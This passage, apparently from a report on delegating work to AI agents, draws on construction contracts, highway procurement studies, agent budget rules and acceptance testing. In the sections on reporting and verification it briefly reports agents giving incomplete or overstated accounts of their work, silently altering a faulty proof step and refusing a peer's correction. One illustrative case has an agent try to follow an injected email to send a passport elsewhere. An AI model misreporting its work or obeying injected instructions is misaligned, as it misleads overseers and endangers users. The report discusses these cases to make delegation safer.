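A report also needs someone who has to act on it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated security incident in which one agent found that the lead agent had isolated the wrong computer. It objected and cited evidence, but the lead refused to change the target, and the error stayed in the final records. NEC4 addresses this with its meetings and its deadline for the project manager. For agents, *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends that the agent send a specific request with evidence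 to a named recipient and remain responsible for the problem, and that the recipient acknowledge any transfer of it.

### Reporting the two currencies

In event (a) of the billing example, the agent finds that 3,000 of the 40,000 records hold amounts in two currencies, which the prompt doesn't mention. Rimkus explains that under NEC4, who pays for unexpected ground conditions depends on what an experienced contractor would have allowed for. Similarly, two currencies would be less of a surprise at a firm with customers abroad. But the agent can report the problem without first deciding whether it should have expected two currencies, because an early warning is due whoever bears the cost.

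The manager could put the threshold in the agent's standing instructions:

> Check the files you have for an answer. If they don't settle the problem and it could make a bill wrong, take the job past its spending limit or deadline, or require a step that nobody can undo, report it before changing any affected records. Put smaller problems in the next regular update.

The currencies meet this threshold because the wrong choice changes what customers pay. A misspelt street name can wait for the four-hourly update.

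NEC4's eight-week notice period is longer than the whole job, so the rule requires the agent to report a problem before starting the next step that the problem affects, much as A201 requires notice before the contractor disturbs the ground. The agent should also look for surprises early. If it copies customers in alphabetical order, it might not reach the foreign ones until Saturday night, but on Friday it can run a query that counts the currencies across all the records. A query is safer than reading a sample, because models sometimes read what they expect instead of what is written. In one test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), models that approved a faulty proof restated the faulty step in a corrected form without mentioning the change.

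The agent's report could read:

> How should I handle 3,000 customer records with amounts in both euros and dollars? Please reply A, B or C by noon on Sunday. Your instructions don't mention currencies, and I found no rule in the finance folder. A wrong choice could put wrong amounts on Monday's bills, and the reconciliation test might not catch it. Option A is to keep each amount in its original currency. I recommend it because it changes no amounts, and I estimate it would take two more hours and $40, within the present limit and deadline. Option B is to convert everything to euros, for which I would need the exchange rate and its date from you. Option C is to leave these customers in the old system for now, which will make their bills late. I have copied 12,000 of the other 37,000 records, and the test found no mismatches among them. I haven't copied or changed any of the 3,000. I'll carry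 on with the others, and if I don't hear from you by noon on Sunday, I'll choose C.

This message follows the advice in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) to name what is at stake, ask a question the reader can answer in one line, list the options with a recommendation, and explain why the agent can't decide. Its last paragraph covers the work already done, which agents tend to leave out. In the tickets that Chen and colleagues collected, agents almost always described the obstacle, but 36% of tickets gave an incomplete account of the work done so far.

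The claim about the 12,000 records also covers only what the test showed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested part of a plugin's start-up with a stand-in for the real client, then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the user's next attempt hung.

While it waits for the manager's answer, the agent can copy the other 25,000 records and prepare option A in a separate draft table, which it can delete later. It shouldn't convert the 3,000 records, send any bills or delete anything from the old system. Stopping all work would waste the weekend, but if the agent also went ahead with the 3,000 records, the answer might arrive after the bills had gone out.

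The message also has to cover what the agent will do if nobody answers. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an agent attach a default to a question for when no answer comes in time. NEC4 can treat a project manager's silence as acceptance because the contractor still has to submit a quotation, which leaves time to settle the price. An agent should default to the option that is easiest to correct, even if it recommends a different one. Here that is option C, because the firm can still send late bills on Tuesday, but if it sends wrong ones, customers may pay the wrong amount before it can correct them.

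If the manager chooses A, that answer covers only the problem in the message. The agent has to ask again if it then finds 500 more records in a third currency.

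## What a change costs, and who pays for it

Once a client and contractor agree that the job has changed, they need to price the change. They focus mostly on the labour and materials for the new work, but the disruption to the rest of the job also costs money. Economists who have studied highway contracts disagree about how much.

### Lump sums, unit prices and cost plus a fee

Here is an invented example of the three usual ways to price a change. A road crew finds soft soil and has to replace it with gravel. Both sides expect about 300 cubic metres, which would cost the contractor $50 each. They could agree on a lump sum of $18,000, a unit price of $60 per cubic metre, or actual cost plus a fixed fee of $3,000. The client pays the same under each method if the estimate is right, but different amounts if it's wrong:

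| Soil replaced | Contractor's cost | Client pays: lump sum | Client pays: unit price | Client pays: cost plus fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m³ | $10,000 | $18,000 | $12,000 | $13,000 |
| 300 m³ | $15,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 400 m³ | $20,000 | $18,000 | $24,000 | $23,000 |

With a lump sum, the contractor loses $2,000 if there are 400 cubic metres of soft soil. With a unit price, the client bears the risk that there is more soil than expected, and the contractor bears the risk that each cubic metre costs more than $50. With cost plus a fee, the client bears both risks. Nobody has to measure anything once the parties agree a lump sum, but a unit price requires someone to measure the soil, and cost plus a fee requires someone to check the contractor's accounts.

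The original contract often sets unit prices, so the parties don't have to negotiate them when the work changes. But a price that was fair for the expected quantity may be unfair for a much larger one. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2006) reports that Caltrans, California's highway department, treats a unit price as open to renegotiation if the quantity differs from the estimate by 25% or more.

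### Adaptation cost

One of those three economists worked on a highway crew as a college student. The crew was laying asphalt over an old concrete road with latex patches in its cracks, and the hot asphalt made the latex explode through the fresh surface. Labourers had to remove the latex from thousands of cracks, mostly with hand tools, while trucks often waited an hour to unload. The contractor wanted to use machines, which required fewer workers but left some latex behind. The state's engineers insisted on hand tools, and the two sides argued at length about compensation.

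The labourers' wages are part of the cost of the changed work, while the idle trucks and the arguments are adaptation costs, the added costs of disruption, rescheduling and bargaining that a change causes. Respondents to a highway procurement survey in *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (2024) agreed that scope changes lead to slow, expensive renegotiation and contribute a lot to total costs.

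### Estimates from California

Contractors' accounts don't usually have a line for adaptation costs, so Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) inferred them from bids. Suppose every bidder on a road project expects Caltrans to pay an extra $1,000 for changes after work starts. If that money were pure profit, competition would lead them to lower their bids by $1,000. If they raise their bids instead, they presumably expect the changes to cost them more than $1,000.

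Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2007), an earlier version of the study, used 414 paving contracts from 1999 and 2000, with 1,938 bids from 271 contractors. For each contract, Caltrans published a list of items, such as tons of asphalt, with estimated quantities. Contractors bid a price per unit for every item, and the lowest total at the estimated quantities won. The average winning bid was $3.2 million, and Caltrans eventually paid about $155,000 more. Caltrans's records also included the quantities actually used and the payments for changes.

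In the model, a contractor chooses its prices to maximise this:

expected profit = (S + A + X + D − K − P − C) × probability of winning

S is the ordinary payment, which is each item's bid price times the quantity actually used, added up over all the items. A is any negotiated adjustment to that payment, X is payment for extra work that wasn't on the list, and D is a deduction for late or poor work, which is a negative number. C is the cost of doing the listed work, and P is a penalty for submitting unusual prices. K is the adaptation cost, which the model assumes is proportional to the size of each payment:

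K = k₁ × (upward adjustments) + k₂ × (downward adjustments) + k₃ × (extra work) + k₄ × (deductions)

Here each payment counts as a positive amount. If changes caused no disruption or haggling, all four k's would be zero, and bidders would lower their bids by a dollar for every extra dollar they expected to receive.

For each dollar of extra work, contractors bid 96 cents more instead of a dollar less, which implies that k₃ is 1.96. That $1.96 includes both adaptation costs and the labour and material for the extra work, which the researchers couldn't observe directly. If labour and material took 90 cents of every dollar, disruption and haggling would account for about $1.06.

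The estimate for deductions was much higher, at $6.36 of adaptation cost for each dollar deducted. At that rate, the median deduction of $6,118 would have cost the state almost $40,000 through higher bids. Bajari and colleagues attribute the higher estimate to the serious disputes that usually accompany deductions. Deductions may also tend to happen on jobs that would have been difficult anyway.

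A problem for the whole method is that a difficult road might attract high bids and also need many changes, even if the changes themselves did no harm. Bajari and colleagues therefore controlled for Caltrans's own cost estimates, which explained almost all of the variation in bids. They also used the fact that some supervising engineers approve changes more readily than others, since the resulting variation in payments was less likely to reflect the difficulty of the road. Their estimates of what changes cost remained large.

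The published version estimates adaptation costs at 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid, which would be $240,000 to $448,000 on a $3.2 million contract. That is much more than the contractors' markups from market power and private information about their costs. Contractors include the adaptation costs they expect in their bids, so the state pays for them even if the job goes smoothly, and the contractor keeps the difference.

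### Vermont and Texas

*Renegotiation of Highway Construction Contracts* (Sicotte, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2013) examined 312 Vermont projects from 2004 to 2009. Over 80% of the highway and bridge projects had change orders, which raised a project's cost by 8% on average. More complex projects had more change orders. The 8% includes payment for the new work and adjustments for fuel and asphalt prices, so it isn't an estimate of adaptation cost.

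Contrary to the California result, a later study of the same projects, *Strategic Bidding and Contract Renegotiation* (Jung, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2016), found that contractors' costs didn't rise disproportionately on projects with renegotiations. Jung and colleagues don't rule out adaptation costs, but conclude that any such costs were too small to detect within the cost of a whole project. They concentrated on changes in the quantity of items already in the contract, and laying more of the same asphalt probably disrupts a job less than redesigning it. That may not explain the whole disagreement, though, since they cite a California estimate of $2.20 in adaptation costs per dollar of work added by quantity increases.

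Texas sharply reduced its spending on change orders starting in the mid-2000s. De Silva, Dunne and colleagues (2015) estimate that changes to projects raised bidders' costs by 4% to 6% before then, and by closer to 1% afterwards. A client known for changing its mind less can apparently get lower bids, though it may also give up some changes that would have produced a better road.

Based on these studies, changes probably add real costs, but the size varies by state and method, and California's 14% looks like the high end. The percentages don't apply to AI agents, which have no equipment sitting idle and don't bid on their tasks.

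### Skewed bids

A contractor who expects particular changes can profit from them by moving money between items in its bid. Bajari and colleagues give an example in which Caltrans estimates 25,000 tons of asphalt, 10,000 square yards of sidewalk and 50 rumble strips. A contractor studies the plans and expects the job to need 5,000 more tons of asphalt and 3,000 fewer square yards of sidewalk. It raises its price for asphalt and lowers its price for sidewalk:

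| | Ordinary bid | Skewed bid |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt, per ton | $25.00 | $26.60 |
| Sidewalk, per square yard | $9.00 | $5.00 |
| Rumble strips, each | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Total at the estimated quantities | $715,250 | $715,250 |
| Payment at the quantities actually used | $813,250 | $833,250 |

The two bids have the same chance of winning, but the skewed one earns the contractor $20,000 more.

Without restraint, the contractor would charge nothing for the sidewalk and recover all the money through the asphalt. But Caltrans can reject a bid with strange prices and renegotiate the price of an item whose quantity rises too far, so the profit equation includes a penalty, P. The 2006 version calculates P for each item from the square of the gap between the bid price and the engineers' usual price, multiplied by the percentage error in the estimated quantity. Doubling the gap therefore quadruples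 the penalty.

Skewing was modest in California, where a contractor that expected an item to overrun by 10% raised the item's price by only about 0.25%. Skewing seems to have mattered more in Vermont, where Sicotte and colleagues found that bids on the most often renegotiated items were 7.5% higher than on items without change orders. Jung and colleagues estimate that strategic bidding added 3% to 4% to profit margins on projects and 7% to 9% on the renegotiated items.

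More competition lowers the winning bid, but it doesn't necessarily solve this, because a contractor with a thin margin has more reason to look for change orders. *Adaptation Costs in Public Works Procurement in Italy* tested this idea and found some support for it.

A company that sells agent work by the item could use the same trick. It might quote the billing firm one cent per customer record and fifty cents per invoice because it expects the firm to remember on Saturday the archived invoices. The firm should ask for prices on likely additions while it can still choose another seller.

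### A fixed price or reimbursed costs

Before the California study, two of its economists, Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis, set out a theory of when to use a fixed price in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (2001). Under a fixed price, the contractor keeps every dollar it saves, so it tries to cut costs. But the client has to negotiate a new price for any change with a contractor who knows more about the costs and no longer has competitors, and both sides waste time and money haggling. If the client reimburses costs instead, changes are easy because the contractor does the new work and sends the bill, but the contractor has little reason to keep that bill low.

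Suppose a fixed price leads a renovation contractor to save $10,000. Each change costs $1,500 in haggling and delay under a fixed price, and $300 if the client reimburses the contractor's costs. With five changes, haggling and delay cost $6,000 more under the fixed price, but it is still $4,000 cheaper overall. With twelve changes, the fixed price is $4,400 more expensive.

The client can also reduce the number of changes by paying for more detailed plans. According to the theory, the client should use complete plans and a fixed price for a simple job, because the plans are cheap. Complete plans for a complex job may cost more than the changes they prevent, in which case the client should accept incomplete plans and reimburse costs.

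Software contracts fit this theory in part. Gopal and colleagues (2003) studied 93 projects by an Indian software vendor and found that uncertainty about the requirements helped explain which projects had fixed prices and which were paid by time and materials. The type of contract also affected the vendor's profit. The basic theory leaves out reputation, but Banerjee and Duflo (2000) found that, among Indian software firms, both the original contract and how overruns were eventually shared varied with signs of a firm's reputation, such as its age and whether it had worked for the client before. A client that trusts a firm to work efficiently has less need for a fixed price.

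Consultants who bill by the day are close to the cost-plus end. If a client wants ten more interviews and the consultant needs four more days at $1,200 a day, the change costs $4,800 and they don't have to negotiate a new rate. But the client can't easily tell whether three days would have been enough. A cap on the number of days limits the bill without requiring a price for every request.

### How sellers charge for agents

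Sellers of AI agents use versions of all three pricing methods. Charging by the token is closest to cost plus a fee, and it especially resembles the cost-plus-a-percentage arrangement that US federal rules forbid, because the seller usually earns more when the agent uses more tokens. This gives the company that builds the model less reason to make it economical, although the model itself earns nothing by working slowly.

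Salesforce has charged something like a unit price for agent work. It launched its Agentforce service in 2024 at $2 per conversation and added a price of $0.10 per action in 2025. Intercom came closer to charging a fixed price for a result. When it introduced its customer-service agent, Fin, in 2023, it charged $0.99 for each conversation the agent resolved. A conversation counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer helped or left without asking for more help.

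When the seller charges per result, it pays for failed attempts, so it has a reason to avoid wasting tokens. It also has a reason to count doubtful results as successes, such as when a customer leaves a conversation but may have given up. Charging per result suits short, similar tasks, where the seller can average the cost over thousands of conversations. It suits a weekend migration less well, because the firm and the seller would have to renegotiate when the manager added the archived invoices.

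Paying by the token, like reimbursing costs, lets the manager add work without negotiating a new price, which is useful when a job is likely to change. A spending limit then serves the same purpose as the consultant's cap on days. It should apply to the particular job, because a monthly limit on the firm's whole account wouldn't stop the migration from using money meant for something else.

### Budgets for agents and their sub-agents

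*Agent Contracts* (2026), by Ye and Tan, opens with a case from late 2025 in which nobody had set a limit. Two agents in a research system got stuck asking each other for clarification. They ran for eleven days before the engineers noticed, and the bill was $47,000.

Under the paper's rules, a contract gives the agent a separate limit for each resource, such as 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5.00 in external costs. The contract ends if the agent uses up any of them. The agent also has a time limit. After each action, software outside the agent counts what the agent has used, so the limits don't depend on the agent's cooperation. The agent sees the running totals and can adjust its plans.

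An agent may give part of its task to other agents, each with its own contract. The sub-agents' budgets can't add up to more than the parent's budget, and the same rule applies if they delegate further. Adding agents therefore can't raise the job's total budget.

The paper suggests holding back a reserve of 10% to 15% and dividing the rest equally, by estimated difficulty, or by request. Suppose the billing agent reserves $90, or 15% of its $600, and divides the other $510 among three sub-agents in the ratio 3:2:1, so they get $255, $170 and $85. If the first finishes after spending $200, the unused $55 goes into the shared reserve, which then holds $145. The billing agent could put that towards the archived invoices without asking the manager for more money.

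The software can count the tokens used by a call to the model only after the call ends, so the limits can prevent the next call but can't stop an expensive one already under way. A delegator who can't spend more than $600 should therefore set the limit somewhat lower, or cap the length of each reply.

The rules don't provide for changes. A contract goes from draft to active and then ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. It has no amended state, so a manager who wanted to raise the limit to $750 would have to cancel the contract and write another. A pause would be simple to add. The paper already suggests a warning when an agent has used 80% of whichever limit is closest, and the agent could stop there and ask whether the manager wants to raise that limit.

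### Four experiments with budgets

Ye and Tan tested their rules with two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. In the first experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. The pair had up to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision with a contract, and no token limit and up to six rounds without one. The contract reduced average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461.

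The pairs with contracts used far less than their 50,000-token limit on average, so the limit can't explain most of the reduction. The lower limit on rounds and the reminders about the budget probably mattered more. Token use among the pairs without contracts had a standard deviation of about 73,000, which suggests that a few cases with very high usage raised their average. With contracts, the share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the test had only 70 problems, so the contract may still have made the agents less successful.

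The second experiment tested the rule for sub-agents. Three agents researched, analysed and reported on each of 50 topics, with 100,000 tokens between them. Their budgets never added up to more than the total. In one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it, because a single call can far exceed the remaining budget.

The third experiment gave a model 50 logic puzzles under three types of contract. The model solved 70% with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, 76% with some reasoning and 60 seconds, and 86% with more reasoning and 90 seconds. A tighter budget can reduce accuracy. But the time limit and the amount of reasoning changed together, and 26% of the runs under the tightest contract timed out, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

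In the fourth, agents wrote urgent public messages for 24 invented crises. Those whose contract set a quality threshold and a limit on rounds used 23% fewer tokens, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything.

Together, the experiments give good evidence that limits prevent runaway spending. They don't show how to budget for a change, because no task changed during a run.

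### The price of the archived invoices

In event (b) of the billing example, the manager writes, "also move the archived invoices." That message can add work in four ways. The agent may have to discard some finished work, such as customer records it copied in a format with no room for links to invoices. It then has to do the new work. It also rereads its history, because a language model generally processes the conversation so far each time it takes a step. Finally, someone has to check the result.

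Suppose there are 20,000 invoices. Redoing the discarded work costs $20, and moving the invoices costs half a cent each, or $100. The agent has 150,000 tokens of history and needs 400 more steps, each of which rereads that history. Sellers often charge less for text the model has recently read, and at 50 cents per million tokens, the rereading costs $30. The agent's part of the bill is $150.

The manager, whose time costs $80 an hour, then compares 100 of the invoices with the originals. At two minutes each, that takes three hours and 20 minutes and costs $267, which is more than everything the agent did. These invented figures show how the balance shifts with the size of the change, assuming that the number of steps grows with the number of invoices:

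| | 200 invoices | 20,000 invoices | 200,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded work | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| New work | $1 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Rereading the history | $0.30 | $30 | $300 |
| Checking 100 invoices | $267 | $267 | $267 |
| Total | $288 | $417 | $1,587 |
| Share spent on checking | 93% | 64% | 17% |

Checking accounts for most of the cost of a small change because the sample size doesn't shrink with the job. It can account for most of the cost of a large change too if the firm needs more certainty. If the manager finds no errors among 100 randomly chosen invoices, the true error rate is probably below 3%, which could still mean up to 600 wrong invoices out of 20,000. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the manager would have to check about 3,000 invoices without finding an error. That would take 100 hours and cost $8,000, so extending the reconciliation test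 to cover invoices would be much cheaper.

If the firm pays by the token, it bears all four costs, even when the agent discards work because it misunderstood the job. If the firm pays a fixed price for each invoice moved, the seller bears the agent's costs, but will reasonably want compensation for work that the manager's change made useless. The firm pays for its own checking either way. A spending limit on the agent doesn't limit that cost, so a manager who looks only at the $150 estimate will badly underestimate the price of the request.

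### Amending the job or starting again

The manager could also give the invoices to a new agent. A new agent doesn't have to reread the old one's history, but it needs a note explaining what the first agent did and decided. With a note of 10,000 tokens, rereading over 400 steps costs $2 instead of $30. If the manager spends 15 minutes checking the note, that costs $20, and the saving falls from $28 to $8. For 200,000 invoices and 4,000 steps, rereading costs $20 instead of $300, and starting again saves $260 after the same check. (Many tools shorten an agent's history automatically, which makes the saving smaller.)

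Restarting is also cheaper when the change makes most of the earlier work useless. If the manager decides on Saturday to switch billing systems, the old agent has few results worth keeping and a long history full of outdated instructions. The firm shouldn't consider the money it has already spent, since continuing won't recover it.

The chance of success matters as well. In programming tests, Huang and colleagues found that even the best system succeeded much less often when a task changed partway through. They didn't compare amended tasks with fresh starts, so the success rates in this example are guesses. Suppose amending the job costs $150 and succeeds half the time, while restarting costs $220 and succeeds 80% of the time. If each failure means repeating the whole attempt, the agent's average bill per success is nearly the same, at $300 for amending and $275 for restarting. But the manager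 also spends $267 checking each attempt, which raises the average cost per success to $834 for amending and $609 for restarting.

For 200 invoices, amending is usually the better choice. The agent's part costs only about $21, and switching to a new agent would save less on rereading than it would cost in the manager's time to check the handover note.

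## When the work counts as done

Checking 100 invoices helps the manager only if someone has decided how good the result has to be. In a contract, that decision goes into the acceptance criteria. Acceptance is the client's agreement that the contractor has delivered what the contract required. The client can accept by signing a form, staying silent or starting to use the work.

### Four different dates

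Suppose a builder finishes an office on 1 June. The owner inspects and accepts it on 10 June, pays the last instalment on 10 July, and finds in November that the roof leaks.

An owner's decision to accept a building is separate from whether the building is complete. The owner might accept an unfinished office because staff need desks, or wrongly refuse a finished one. Under A201, paying the builder or moving in doesn't count as accepting work that departs from the contract. The builder may also remain liable for the roof after acceptance, often under a warranty. US federal supply contracts generally make the government's acceptance final, except in cases of hidden defects, fraud and gross mistakes that amount to fraud.

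Acceptance matters because it usually entitles the contractor to the rest of the money and makes it harder for the client to complain later. In American sales law, for example, a buyer who has accepted goods has to prove that they were defective.

### Lists, tests, signatures and silence

Builders rarely finish everything at once, so construction contracts use a stage called substantial completion. A201 defines it as the point when the owner can use the building for its intended purpose. The builder lists what remains to be finished or corrected, such as a missing door handle. The architect inspects the building and issues a certificate with the date of substantial completion and a deadline for the remaining items. The owner moves in and holds back enough money to cover the unfinished work. The builder still has to finish or correct anything left off the list.

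An agent's final report could serve as this list, but the delegator should ask for the list, because no agent in Schmalbach's experiment stated known limitations when given an ordinary prompt.

Software clients usually run acceptance tests. The client has a set period, often a few weeks, to test the software against the agreed criteria and report defects by severity. The contractor fixes the defects, and the client tests again. Contracts commonly let software pass with minor defects but not serious ones. After repeated failures, the client may be able to reject the software or keep it at a lower price.

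Consultants send a draft report, revise it once or twice in response to comments, and get the client's written sign-off. By signing, the client confirms that the report covers the agreed questions, not that the advice is good.

Many contracts also treat silence or use as acceptance. If the client reports no defects by the deadline, or starts running its business on the software, the contractor can claim the final payment. This protects contractors from clients who never answer. The rule is less useful for agents, which have no final payment to wait for, and it's risky for a delegator who has ten finished jobs to review. When a tool marks a job "completed" because the agent has stopped, the label shows only that the agent considers the work done.

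### The wrong brand of pipe

Criteria for completion can require that the work conform to the specification or that it serve its purpose. Work usually does both or neither, but in two well-known cases it served its purpose without conforming to the specification.

In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), a builder had built a country house in New York for about $77,000. The specification called for wrought-iron pipe made by Reading. Months after moving in, the owner, Kent, learned that a subcontractor's oversight had left the house with much pipe from other manufacturers. The architect told the builder to replace it. Most of the pipe was inside finished walls, so replacing it would have meant demolishing large parts of the house. The builder refused and sued for the last $3,483.46 of the price.

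New York's highest court ruled for the builder by four votes to three. The builder had offered evidence that the other pipe differed only in the name stamped on it. Judge Cardozo held that a builder is still entitled to payment after a trivial and innocent departure from the specification. The owner can normally deduct the cost of putting the work right. But if that cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit, the owner can deduct only the difference in value, which here was little or nothing.

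Cardozo qualified the rule in two ways. A builder who deliberately departs from the specification can't rely on it, and the parties can make exact compliance a condition of payment if they say so clearly. The dissenting judges thought Kent was entitled to the pipe he had ordered, whatever his reason for wanting it.

### A pool that was too shallow

The English case *Ruxley Electronics v Forsyth* (1995) concerned a preference that did matter to the client. Forsyth ordered a garden swimming pool and asked for a maximum depth of 7 feet 6 inches, a foot more than originally planned, so he would feel safe diving. The finished pool was 6 feet 9 inches deep at most and about 6 feet where people would dive. The trial judge found that it was still safe for diving and that the shallower depth hadn't reduced its value. A new pool would have cost £21,560, more than the first one.

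The Court of Appeal awarded Forsyth the full £21,560. The House of Lords restored the trial judge's award of £2,500 for loss of amenity, meaning the pleasure Forsyth had expected from a deeper pool. Rebuilding would have been unreasonable, and the judge had found that Forsyth didn't intend to do it. But an award of nothing would have let a contractor ignore any preference that didn't affect the market price.

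Both courts relied on the high cost of redoing the work, a reason that is much weaker for agents. If an agent uses the wrong software library, replacing it may cost only a few dollars, so a delegator can insist on the specification more often than Kent could. The reason is strong again when other work already depends on the mistake or when the agent has done something irreversible.

Kent's specification also left unclear whether "Reading" meant that brand or just pipe of that quality. An agent that can't get the specified library similarly has to work out whether an equivalent would do. A delegator can answer that beforehand with a brief explanation, such as "use this library, because our security team has approved it".

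### The Queensland Health payroll

The opposite case, work that follows the specification but doesn't serve its purpose, can be far more expensive. In December 2007, the Australian state of Queensland hired IBM for a programme that included a new payroll system for its health department. Officials feared that the old system was about to fail, so IBM agreed to build a basic interim replacement quickly, for A$6.2 million. *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (Chesterman, 2013), the report of a public inquiry, describes how the project went wrong.

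The parties allowed about a month to define the scope. A witness told the inquiry that scoping had taken three years on another health organisation's successful project. Queensland Health didn't communicate all its requirements, and IBM's statement of work recorded open issues that might lead to changes. Some officials assumed that IBM had to deliver a working payroll system whatever the documents contained, while IBM thought it had to build what the documents described. Nobody resolved the disagreement before the work went ahead.

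About 220 changes followed. In mid-2008, the state paid IBM A$1.88 million for a delay of six and a half weeks. A year later, it agreed to Change 184, which cost A$9 million and was supposed to settle the scope permanently. The official who authorised it hadn't read even the basic documents behind it. At least six more changes came after that. IBM eventually received A$25.7 million, more than four times the original price, and the system took three times as long as planned.

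The test plan had sensible criteria. It ranked defects from Severity 1, which stopped everything, to Severity 4, which was cosmetic. Severity 2 included incorrect pay. The system wasn't supposed to enter or leave acceptance testing until IBM had resolved every defect of Severity 1 or 2.

Four rounds of testing found 2,422 defects. The last round found 14 Severity 1 defects and 805 Severity 2 defects. The test manager, Brett Cowan, estimated that about three-quarters of the reported defects were genuine.

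The state and IBM dealt with this partly by changing the criteria:

- In May 2009, the project board agreed to disregard the severity ratings and consider only what had to work at launch.
- In July, the parties reclassified some Severity 2 defects as Severity 3, so that testing could move to its next stage.
- In September, the system entered the last round with 11 Severity 2 defects outstanding.
- In December, Change 208 replaced the requirement to resolve Severity 2 defects with a requirement for a plan to manage them. It also deemed the system to have passed.

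In January 2010, Cowan reported 26 known defects of Severity 1 or 2 and warned that the untested parts probably contained more. He gave the state a choice between delaying for a full test and accepting the risk. The state launched the system in March, and many employees received the wrong pay or none.

IBM argued that a "defect" meant a failure to meet a requirement the client had communicated. Cowan had instead tested whether realistic cases produced correct pay, because Queensland Health had never agreed to IBM's list of requirements. Chesterman sided with Cowan. Testing against IBM's list would have revealed fewer of the faults that affected pay, and a missing rule can make an employee's pay wrong even if nobody told IBM about it.

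The payments to IBM were a small part of the cost. *Evidence of Testing* (Ross, 2013), a blog post from Cowan's testing firm, quotes the inquiry's estimate of about A$1.2 billion over the following eight years for a payroll covering 78,000 staff. The Queensland Government's *Health Payroll Commission of Inquiry announced* gives an earlier estimate of at least A$1.25 billion. These totals presumably include the ordinary expense of running a payroll, so they overstate what the failure cost.

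Chesterman identified no breach of contract, because the parties had agreed to the changes needed to authorise their departures from it. The formal change procedure didn't protect the state, because it let both sides approve a system that wasn't ready.

### Splitting a task until someone can check it

Delegators can avoid disputes over whether work is finished by delegating only tasks with a clear test. Tomašev and colleagues call this contract-first decomposition. Before handing over a task, the delegator asks whether someone can verify the result precisely and with reasonable effort. If not, the delegator splits the task into smaller parts until each one can be verified that way.

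The billing migration splits fairly well into steps that can be checked separately. The agent could export the records, convert their format, load them and produce draft bills. The delegator could check the export by counting records, the conversion by validating the fields, the load with the reconciliation test, and the draft bills by comparing them with the old system's.

The method has two weaknesses. Parts that pass separately may not work together, so the whole job needs its own test. Some qualities also disappear when someone splits the task, as in Tomašev and colleagues' example of designing a compelling logo. A delegator can check that the logo has two colours, remains legible on a phone and comes in the right file format, but a logo can meet these conditions and still be dull. They expect such tasks to need a person's preferences and several rounds of feedback.

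For work judged by taste, the contract can specify the process instead. The delegator could ask for six rough logos, choose two for development and allow two rounds of revision. This limits the cost and gives the delegator a chance to recognise what they want, though they might still like none of the logos. Splitting the task still helps separate the checks software can do from the judgement a person has to make.

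### Payment on proof

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, make completion a statement that a computer can check. Their example is a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The contract has constraints, which must hold throughout the job, and a goal:

constraints: spending ≤ €2,000; passport recipients ⊆ {consulate}; rating(h) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel h

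goal: a booking for each of nights 1, 2 and 3; visa = granted

The family places €300 in escrow with the Airlock, a program that holds the money until the contract's conditions for releasing it are met. The Airlock also controls the agent's access to its tools. For every action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the constraints will hold whatever the tool returns. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

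In an illustrative session, the agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating, and the hotel then gets a rating of 5. The agent also reads an email telling it to send the passport to a strange address, and the Airlock blocks it from doing so. The agent claims payment before the visa arrives and gets nothing. Once the agent can prove it has met the goal, the Airlock releases the €300 without asking the family.

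Under this arrangement, the agency can collect only for finished work, and the family can't refuse to pay for it. The arrangement is stricter than Cardozo's rule because if the consulate refuses the visa, the family gets back the whole €300 even if the agent has booked all three nights. The parties would have to write any partial payment into the contract beforehand.

A proof covers only what the parties have expressed formally. If the family enters the wrong dates, the agent can prove that it booked them. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can't fix a contract that has the wrong terms. The proof also depends on accurate descriptions of the tools. If a booking site confirms a room that doesn't exist, the agent may still be able to prove that the family has a room.

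For matters of judgement, the parties also choose an "expert" when they sign and assume its verdict is true. The expert could be a particular model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews. The agent then proves that the model gave the hotel at least 7 out of 10, which doesn't prove that the family will like it.

### Passing tests and being accepted

How much that difference matters depends on how often automatic checks agree with clients. The most direct evidence comes from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Professionals completed them in a median of 11.5 hours, at a median price of $200. Three reviewers compare each agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well.

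When the benchmark launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Scores have since risen to 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, but both organisations that run the benchmark publish 15.8%.) These were the top scores in July 2026, and newer models may do better.

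The center also built an automated judge, an agent that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The center set the judge's threshold to match people's overall acceptance rate for older models, about 3%. But among newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, which is 2.9 and 2.3 times the rates at which people accepted them. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so such a judge may be useful for choosing between agents but not for approving their work.

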